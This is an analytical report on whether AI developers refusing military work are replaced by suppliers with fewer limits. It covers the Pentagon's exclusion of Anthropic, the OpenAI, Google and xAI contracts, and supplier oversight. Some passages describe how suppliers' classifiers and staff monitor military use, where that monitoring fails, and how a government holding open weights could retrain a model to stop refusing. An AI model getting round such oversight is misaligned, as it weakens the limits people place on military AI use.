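In February 2019, Microsoft employees published an open letter opposing a $480 million contract to adapt the company's HoloLens augmented-reality headset for soldiers, objecting that the Army wanted the device to increase lethality. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued months earlier that a company that withdrew from military work would have less say in the debate about how to use new technology responsibly.

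Microsoft stayed, so its case can be compared with the refusals. There is no public sign that it used its position to limit what the Army did with the headset. In 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years.

Public bodies then checked the headset. The Pentagon's testing office found that it gave soldiers headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army might waste the money. Congress refused most of the funds requested to buy more units in 2023, and in 2025 the Army let Anduril, a defence technology company, take over the programme. The state could judge the headset well because soldiers could wear it and report what happened, which is easier than detecting a flaw in a language model. The case also shows that a large supplier can lose a programme for reasons unrelated to ethics.

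### Police facial recognition

Three companies announced limits on supplying facial recognition to police in the same week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition tool for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

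These withdrawals reduced the supply of facial recognition to police less than the headlines implied. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to US police departments. Amazon had few publicly known police customers. The best documented, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, suspended its use of Amazon's tool. Most police forces that used facial recognition bought it from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling it.

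Clearview AI said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its product in January 2020, five months before the withdrawals, although news reports often present it as the company that filled the gap. The product lets police compare a photograph with billions of images copied from the internet without the consent of the people in them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract with Clearview in August 2020, which shows that demand continued but not that Clearview displaced another supplier. Its later growth might have happened even if Amazon had stayed.

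Clearview did operate under looser limits in one important respect, because its searches cover people who have never had contact with the police. Washington County had used Rekognition to search its own jail photographs. The main restrictions on Clearview came from public law. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private businesses in the United States and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Several cities, including San Francisco and Boston, banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. Congress did not pass the national law that Microsoft had asked for.

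The effect on testing was contrary to the adverse-selection argument. Amazon had never submitted Rekognition to the face recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. Clearview submitted its algorithm in 2021 and scored well, so the government came to know more about the accuracy of the supplier with the worse reputation. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that 13 of 14 agencies using outside facial recognition systems lacked up-to-date information on which ones their employees used. This problem existed before the withdrawals, and no supplier's policy would have fixed it.

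The withdrawals also had exceptions. IBM later won a contract to work on a British government biometrics system that includes face matching for police. IBM said the contract was consistent with its position because the system was not for mass surveillance.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company announced that it had disabled a set of cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

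Microsoft could enforce the limit because it ran the servers, but it needed journalists to tell it that someone was breaking the rule. An earlier review had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. Because of its privacy commitments, the company did not read the customer's data and relied instead on its own business records. Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

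The evidence about a replacement is limited. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this to the newspaper. An Israeli official told the Associated Press that the cut-off would not damage the military's operational capabilities, but an official would probably say this whether or not it was true.

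If the data did go to Amazon, the new arrangement may contain fewer limits. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that Israel's main government cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021, forbids the companies from suspending service even if an agency breaks their terms of use. It is not publicly known whether that contract would cover the unit's recordings. The reported clause suggests that a government can prepare for a refusal years in advance by buying from suppliers that have agreed not to cut off service.

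### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who left and why | Who took over | Limits afterwards | What the state lost or learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 1970–73 | MIT, after protests over missiles | The same laboratory, now independent | MIT's review of proposals ended | Lost very little |
| Stanford, 1969–70 | Stanford, after protests over military research | SRI, now independent, and some new firms | Trustees imposed none on SRI | Kept most of the known expertise |
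| Google, 2018–19 | Google, after staff protests over Maven | Probably Xnor.ai, until early 2020; reportedly also Microsoft and Amazon | Unknown | Some delay possible; adopted ethics principles |
| Microsoft headset, 2019 | Nobody; Microsoft overruled its staff | Anduril in 2025, for other reasons | No new ones known | Public testers found serious faults |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, over civil rights | Existing vendors kept selling | Mainly state and city law | One known police user lost its tool |
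| Microsoft in Israel, 2025 | Microsoft, over surveillance of civilians | Reportedly Amazon; unconfirmed | Possibly fewer | Israel reported no operational loss |

Stanford and MIT fit the adverse-selection argument best. In both cases the work continued, and an institution that had wanted to restrict it lost the power to do so. The Israeli case would fit too if the reports about Amazon are right. Maven supports only the weaker claim that the state still wants the work and can find someone to do it. No public evidence shows that the later suppliers set fewer limits than Google had.

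The Pentagon's ethics principles count against the argument that oversight weakens when safety-focused developers leave, because a refusal helped persuade the Pentagon to write them. Facial recognition gives the argument little support, since the companies that left had sold little to the police and public law supplied some of the missing limits. None of the cases is good evidence for the argument's final step, that fewer limits lead to a state knowing less about the systems it uses. After the refusals, the Navy still had the Draper engineers and the Maven team still had Google's algorithms.

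The two university cases are also the least like Anthropic's. A university that divests a laboratory hands over its staff, equipment and contracts together, so the work is almost certain to continue, whereas an AI developer that leaves keeps its engineers and future models. In all five refusals, the organisation itself withdrew, but Anthropic was excluded by the Pentagon.

Even if the work continued elsewhere after all five refusals, that would be weak evidence of a general rule. If the true chance of replacement were 71 per cent, the break-even point in the earlier example, five independent refusals would all lead to replacement about 18 per cent of the time. The cases are also not independent, because the same few companies appear in several of them.

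These refusals are not a random sample, because people remember them for the protests, leaks and well-known companies involved. A project that ended quietly when its supplier left would produce no story about a replacement, and a company that never bid, perhaps because of the contracting obstacles that Bowne described, would leave no public refusal to study. Secrecy hides other cases, probably unevenly, because an intelligence agency has more reason to conceal a capability it lost than one it replaced.

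## Whether replacement suppliers work under fewer limits

By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of Claude's classified work to other companies' models, according to an estimate by Emil Michael reported in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Palantir's Maven platform had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

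Michael and Sankar described how well the new models work. The adverse-selection argument also requires the new suppliers to set fewer limits than Anthropic, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's prohibitions applied even to lawful uses, but the company could not see or block a breach. A fair comparison therefore has to cover whether each supplier can see or block breaches, as well as what its contract forbids.

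### The public terms

Nobody has published a complete contract for any of the replacement suppliers, though OpenAI has released excerpts from its own. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The papers include one OpenAI contract for classified networks, but by September the government had not handed over the equivalent papers for Google and xAI. The evidence on those two companies comes from officials and press reports.

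| Supplier and date | Permitted use | Named prohibitions | Where the model runs | Who monitors use | Can the supplier stop service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2026 | All lawful use | None public | Classified systems; host not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI, February 2026, amended in March | All lawful purposes | Deliberate domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons, or taking other high-stakes decisions, where the rules require a human | Cloud only | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff | It can terminate if the government breaks the terms |
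| Google, April 2026 | Any lawful government purpose | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | Classified networks; host not public | Not public | No veto over lawful operations; right to terminate not public |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, May 2026 | Lawful operational use | None public | Secret and more highly classified networks | Not public | Not public |

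xAI's terms are the most obscure of the three frontier developers'. A defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for classified systems, and the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not comment. It had offered the government custom models, staff with security clearances and embedded engineers since 2025, as TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported. Those engineers might notice a misuse, but nothing public shows whether they could object to it.

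The Intercept notes that OpenAI's papers have a section headed "System Oversight" and that xAI's and Google's do not. This is weak evidence of looser terms, because the xAI and Google papers released so far cover the earlier prototype work, not the classified deployments.

More is known about Google's agreement, which The Information first reported in the last week of April. According to PYMNTS, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons and their choice of targets, unless people properly supervise and control it. This clause is more specific than OpenAI's published wording because it mentions target selection. But "should not" may express an intention without creating a duty, and the exception for human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would let the Pentagon carry out mass surveillance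 if a person supervised it.

The same contract gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's terms as more permissive than OpenAI's, mainly because OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings and filters. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the stated limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

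A company that has given up its say over how a customer uses its general model may still decline particular projects. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

The agreements announced on 1 May are hard to compare because the eight companies do different jobs. Michael divided them into open-source developers, developers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was on the list with OpenAI and Google. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. It is not clear whether the three developers with earlier agreements signed new terms. A company's acceptance of "lawful operational use"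 may be weak evidence of the limits on the models running on its computers if it mainly rents those computers out.

### How OpenAI says it protects the same limits

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It argues that other AI developers, which it does not name, relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI says its own limits also rely on where the model runs, what software surrounds it and who works with it.

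OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not for edge devices, which run a model on board. It concludes that its technology cannot power fully autonomous weapons. The limit does rule out one important design, an autonomous weapon that keeps working when an enemy jams its communications, because that weapon needs a model on board. But a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server, and planning software could choose targets in the cloud before launch. For those cases OpenAI depends on its other safeguards.

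One of OpenAI's safeguards is what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers it runs and updates to detect forbidden uses. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training, and that it alone decides how the stack works. If so, an official who wanted help with a forbidden task would have to get past both a model trained to refuse and a separate program designed to detect such requests.

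A disputed document raises doubts about how much refusal the Pentagon will tolerate from AI models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause in the document that asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Intercept, which published the article, is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.

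If OpenAI's account is correct, a replacement supplier resisted a Pentagon demand and kept the contract. Either way, the Pentagon apparently wanted a model that refused less. That does not necessarily mean it wanted a model willing to cross the red lines, since models often refuse legitimate work, and Anthropic had also reduced refusals in Claude Gov. Outsiders would need to know which refusals disappeared to judge the effect.

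OpenAI's third safeguard is its staff with security clearances. Its February contract amendment lets the company place engineers with military commands to help officials install and use the system. These engineers may see what the model is used for, which Anthropic could not. But their job is to make the system useful, and a company that wants to keep the contract may not encourage them to complain. OpenAI says safety researchers with clearances will also be involved. The "System Oversight" section might explain what any of these people can do about misuse, but the government redacted all of it.

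### Who decides what is lawful

Under an "all lawful purposes" contract, the customer's lawyers decide first what the law permits, and they may do so in secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, argued in a letter to Hegseth that this standard leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties. The Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, and no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons, so a supplier that follows the law may not limit it much in either area.

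OpenAI's best answer is an amendment it announced on 2 March. The original wording barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. The new wording prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, explicitly including the use of personal data bought from companies. This closes much of the legal gap that concerned Anthropic, and shows that the Pentagon was willing to accept a specific restriction alongside its "all lawful purposes" standard.

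The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new text leave some surveillance outside the prohibition. For example, an analyst investigating a foreign network may collect messages from Americans who were not the target. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its contracts allow this, but the published excerpts do not show whether they do.

The March terms bar the Pentagon's intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These agencies include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that such use would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The restriction covers only that contract. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that the company already had a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare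 command when it made the announcement. The Cyber Command contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement about intelligence agencies, but its terms may differ from the March terms.

The weapons clause is weaker. OpenAI's public red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids the model to direct them independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no rule requires human control, the clause does not apply, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have. In those cases, OpenAI relies mainly on its cloud-only deployment to prevent this use.

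A related objection is that the Pentagon could change its policy. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpts only partly support this. They cite the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control and the references to surveillance statutes give no dates, apart from the years in the statutes' names. Another part of the contract may tie the limits to today's rules, but no published sentence does so.

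OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. But the two sides might disagree about whether a use was lawful, and so whether it broke the terms. OpenAI's control over its own classifiers would then be more useful than the right to terminate, because the company could block the use without first winning the legal argument. No public case has shown whether it would do so against the wishes of a major customer.

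### What a supplier can see and stop

A company that runs its own model can inspect requests but may not be able to tell what they are for. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find everyone whose phone was near two addresses on the same evening. The addresses might belong to suspected foreign agents or to the organisers of a protest, and the prompt could look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a classifier would need information about the investigation that the analyst had no reason to type in.

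Suppliers have more difficulty recognising what their models are being used for when an office uses several. An office could clean its location data with one company's model, match phones to names with another's and write the report with a third. Each supplier would see an ordinary data-processing task. An employee with a security clearance working beside the analyst might understand the whole project, but could not lawfully tell the public about it.

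Suppliers also adapt models for government use. Claude Gov is one such model, and xAI offered custom ones. Training can change which requests a model refuses, so tests of the public version may not reliably predict how the version on a classified network behaves. If only the supplier and the customer can test the adapted version, outsiders have to rely on their account of its limits.

The developer of an open-weight model may have no control over how a customer uses it. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Michael described open-source AI as a new effort at the department when he announced the May agreements. The likely suppliers are Nvidia, which publishes such models, and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. A department with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests,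 and the developer would not know and could not withdraw the copy. A licence could still forbid some uses, but the developer would probably learn of a violation only through a leak or a lawsuit.

Open weights help the government oversee its suppliers. The department can keep one version for as long as it likes and test it without asking permission. Michael's fear that Anthropic might train unwanted behaviour into an update would not apply, although the original model could still contain hidden faults. But open weights can also remove the limits a supplier places on the state.

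### The strike on a school in Minab

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. They were still on the Pentagon's classified networks the next day, when the United States went to war with Iran. That morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

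US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of a Palantir platform that ran Claude. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had not released its review of the strike by September, when Bloomberg reported that the review blamed faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the Bloomberg report, identifies the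 AI system as Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Even if Maven contributed to the error, that would not show what Claude did, because the platform combines many sources and tools.

More than three months after the strike, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could not say whether Claude had been involved. This is strong evidence that a restrictive supplier may see very little of how its model is used. In this respect, the Pentagon did not lose an outside observer when it replaced Claude on Maven. OpenAI might learn more in a similar case, if its monitoring works as the company describes.

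Anthropic's limits also did not address the kind of failure Bloomberg described. A person can approve a target using old information and still satisfy a rule against autonomous weapons. Neither Anthropic's policy nor any published replacement contract sets a minimum time for human review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to consider an AI weapon's decision, because an operator with less time may simply rubber-stamp it, Axios reported. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams could have worked at once and spent much longer on each target, so the average does not show that anyone rushed.

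A contractual limit can still matter when the supplier cannot see how its system is used, because officials and their lawyers may obey the contract and never start a programme it forbids. The Pentagon was determined to remove Anthropic's two prohibitions, which suggests that it expected them to affect its choices. Nobody has reported that the Minab strike broke Anthropic's terms, so the strike is not evidence against this kind of influence.

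### Senator Warren's request for the contracts

Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July to ask for the full terms agreed with all eight companies, including changes proposed during the negotiations. She asked whether the terms were identical, how xAI's February agreement differed from the May agreements, whether OpenAI's wording had changed, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it had refused to give Anthropic. The answer to the last question would show how far the May suppliers had accepted a uniform standard.

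Warren also asked whether the Pentagon used AI to select targets or analyse bulk data about Americans, whether it planned to change its autonomous weapons directive, and how it compared the accuracy of different companies' models. She asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

The letter set a deadline of 20 July, and no public reply is known. Warren had already asked about the contracts in March and complained that the Pentagon had provided no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. The papers released in September came from the lawsuit and answer few of the questions.

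### How strong the evidence is for each supplier

The argument that a replacement supplier works under fewer limits is strongest for Google. Several outlets have repeated details of its contract, but they all rely on The Information, so they don't independently confirm its report. If the report is accurate, Google gave up both the contractual veto and some of the technical control that might have replaced it. Its statements about surveillance and weapons could still influence officials, but Google would have little power to enforce them.

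xAI probably has fewer contractual limits than Anthropic, because it accepted the standard that Anthropic rejected and has named no exceptions. How it controls Grok in practice is unknown. The Future of Life Institute's finding that xAI shows no sign of a meaningful safety team makes strong private safeguards less likely, but it is not evidence about the classified service.

The evidence does not show that OpenAI works under fewer limits overall than Anthropic did. OpenAI's published weapons clause is looser than Anthropic's prohibition, but its amended surveillance clause is close to Anthropic's. OpenAI may also have more power to detect and block misuse than Anthropic had. A log of blocked requests and the redacted oversight section would show whether it does.

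Too little is public to rank the other five companies by the limits they work under. An open-weight model run without its developer would have fewer supplier controls than Claude, which only Anthropic could retrain, but the public does not know which open models the Pentagon has used. Tillipman calls governing military AI through agreements with suppliers "regulation by contract". One drawback is that the public cannot compare the rules for each model without seeing contracts that the government keeps secret.

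## Whether governments become dependent on the suppliers that remain

A government can resist a supplier's terms only if it can manage without that supplier. Three measures show how dependent it is: the number of suppliers it could use for a task, the time and money it would need to switch, and the capability it would lose without a given supplier. A government can do well on one measure and still be dependent. An army with five approved suppliers still depends on its current one if switching takes a year, and switching quickly is little help if the alternatives do the job badly.

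The number of suppliers the Pentagon could use for classified work rose after it excluded Anthropic. If the adverse-selection argument is right, governments should instead become more dependent on the remaining suppliers as careful developers leave.

### Three frontier developers among eight companies

By July 2025, the Pentagon had given awards to four frontier developers (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on a classified network, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The department apparently had only one usable supplier for classified work, Anthropic, and it excluded that company.

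Of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) are independent developers of frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are there mainly as cloud hosts, although Microsoft and Amazon also develop models. Nvidia mainly sells chips but also publishes some open-weight models. Reflection had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon chose it.

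Officials may have had fewer than three developers to choose from at first. The department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements for Claude in classified work in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini only on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The three developers also have ties to the other companies on the list. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and both OpenAI and xAI use Nvidia's chips, so trouble at one company could affect several others.

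How the work is divided among suppliers matters too. Economists often estimate an "effective number" of suppliers by squaring each supplier's share of the work, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The effective number is 3 if three suppliers each do a third of the work, but about 1.5 if one does 80 per cent and the others do 10 per cent each. The Pentagon has not published its suppliers' shares of the work.

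The Pentagon's decisions to add suppliers and to exclude Anthropic were separate, and they had opposite effects on the number of suppliers. If it had brought in the other three developers and kept Anthropic, it would have four. Emil Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He gave the example of a department that had relied on Gemini, or some other model, which then fell behind its competitors. By that reasoning, the Pentagon needed more suppliers even without the dispute. The dispute may have sped up the search, however, because officials now had a deadline.

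Smaller companies might eventually increase the number of suppliers. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that defence AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors. But a start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's model is not an alternative to OpenAI. The number of suppliers could also fall if the designation deters companies from defence work. In October, 17 former US officials from both parties warned that the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

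### Removing Claude from Maven

The best evidence on switching suppliers comes from Maven, which began as a project to analyse drone footage and became Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, cites several news reports that Claude was the main AI tool of US Central Command, which ran the war in Iran. Staff used it through Maven to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, adds that Maven helped rank targets in real time.

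Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. A commander who lost access to Claude would still have the weapons and the data, but staff would need longer to make sense of the data.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The delays come because engineers must disconnect the old model from each tool that uses it, and the new one needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

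Staff must also learn how the new model fails. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which prompts work badly and which answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, worried that it would get slightly worse early in the transition. Staff might keep looking for Claude's usual mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement makes.

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February reflected this difficulty. He banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic but said the company would continue to supply the department, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later told the D.C. Circuit that it was contradictory to require Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it, according to Clearinghouse.

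Abiri writes that Claude continued to process targets after the ban because it was too deeply integrated to remove. The continued use alone does not establish that reason, because the President's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop. Better evidence comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said in March that the department would need more than a month just to begin moving its operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

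The 180-day deadline passed at the start of September. On 10 September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October, a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish article based on BBC reporting. Removal therefore took about seven months from the President's order and was completed up to five weeks late. Genbeta reports that nobody has explained the delay, so it is unclear whether offices had formal extensions or exemptions or simply missed the deadline.

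Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago". But Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, said the military used Claude until late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to make the change look quick, and the former officials may not have seen the latest systems. Perhaps most of Maven's users had switched while a few tools still ran Claude. In both accounts, Claude was in use somewhere on classified systems in September.

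The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude while continuing the work. It could have switched Claude off in a day if it had been willing to lose the tool, so it needed Anthropic's product for that long after deciding that the company was a danger to national security.

### What the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude

The third measure, lost capability, has the weakest evidence. Michael and Palantir gave favourable accounts of the change, which suggest that the Pentagon lost little, but Genbeta's sources described Claude as fundamental for processing large amounts of information. Both accounts may be right, because a fundamental tool can still have a good substitute. The Pentagon has not published tests that compare the models on the same military tasks.

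One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, which prevented them from building AI agents or connecting the model to an email inbox. Claude would have had the same restrictions on that platform, so this is not a fair comparison of Claude with its replacements.

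The government's interest in Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, is stronger evidence that the government lost something by excluding the company. The Pentagon's own use of the model has reportedly grown, and Judge Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing work on it with Anthropic in several sensitive areas. Lin thought these discussions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

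An agency that seeks a model from a company it has banned probably thinks no permitted model is as good for the task. It might also want to study what an enemy could do with Mythos, which would not mean that it depended on the model for its own work. The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but it is unclear whether that statement covered Mythos.

Different parts of the government also disagreed about the company. On 2 September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said, "We trust Anthropic." Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Civilian agencies could therefore buy from four frontier developers, while the Pentagon could buy from three.

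### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon can reply that it was already dependent and that the exclusion was its way of ending that dependence. The America First Policy Institute, Thayer's think tank, told the D.C. Circuit that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

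In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) explain how ordinary business decisions can create such a risk. A supplier can build refusals into a model or its terms of service. An update can change the model's errors or its willingness to answer. The supplier can also raise the price, delay access or end the service. Once an institution has built its routines around the model, the possibility that it might do so gives the supplier bargaining power. The supplier may also know things about the model's behaviour that the customer cannot check. Over time, officials may come to believe they should do only what the product allows.

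The events of 2026 support much of this argument. A war began the day after the order to remove Claude, and the Pentagon then needed seven months to finish removing it. If Anthropic had withdrawn its support when the war began, commanders would have had to fight with an unmaintained tool or without it. Anthropic had offered to help with a handover, but a military cannot assume that every supplier will do so. The government, unlike its suppliers, also answers to the public for the conduct of a war.

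But the argument applies to every supplier. Anthropic could not shut down a Claude model after delivery, whereas OpenAI runs its service in the cloud and updates the safety systems itself. Replacing Anthropic with OpenAI reduced the contractual risk, because OpenAI has promised the Pentagon more in its contract. But it may have increased the technical risk, because OpenAI probably has more technical power to interrupt the service.

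The Pentagon's best reply is that a supplier's power matters less than its willingness to use it, and Anthropic had said openly which lawful uses it opposed. This is a reason to prefer suppliers that agree with the department today, but doing so gives less protection against a supplier that later changes its policy, as Google did after 2018, or has a long outage. The department can reduce those risks only by making any supplier easier to replace.

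### Building systems that can change models

Wei and Shu propose to do this through the design of the system. They want the state to have what they call decision sovereignty, which includes control over which model handles a task, when it changes versions, what its answers may influence and who approves an action. Companies would still supply the models, but the state would own the software around them.

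In this design, a request enters through a controlled interface that records where its data came from. One or more models analyse the data and return their results in a common format, so the rest of the system does not depend on one company's output format. The state's own software checks the results against its rules and, if needed, consults another model. People review the results at fixed points, and no model's output can trigger a weapon or another serious action by itself. The system logs the model, its version, the prompts and the human decisions, so investigators can reconstruct what happened and engineers can return to an earlier version.

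The design also needs a fallback for when a model is unavailable, even if it does less. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon could have asked Maven's users that question in 2025, when Claude was the only model known to be on its classified networks.

Wei and Shu report no experiments and keep the workings of their own system secret. Their paper is a reasonable list of features to ask for, but it is not evidence that such a system works in war.

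Keeping models interchangeable also costs money. Engineers must test every model, not just the one in use, and a common format may leave out features that only one model has. Suppose staying ready to switch costs 10 units a year and reduces the damage from a forced switch from 100 units to 30. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a forced switch is above about 14 per cent a year, or roughly one switch every seven years.

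The design can also move dependence from the model's developer to the company that owns the software around it. Palantir could change the models inside Maven, but Poulson reported that the Pentagon had certified Palantir as the only supplier of the platform. Counting models therefore understates how much Maven's users depend on one company. Wei and Shu avoid this problem by having the state own the surrounding software, but the state would then need engineers to build and maintain it.

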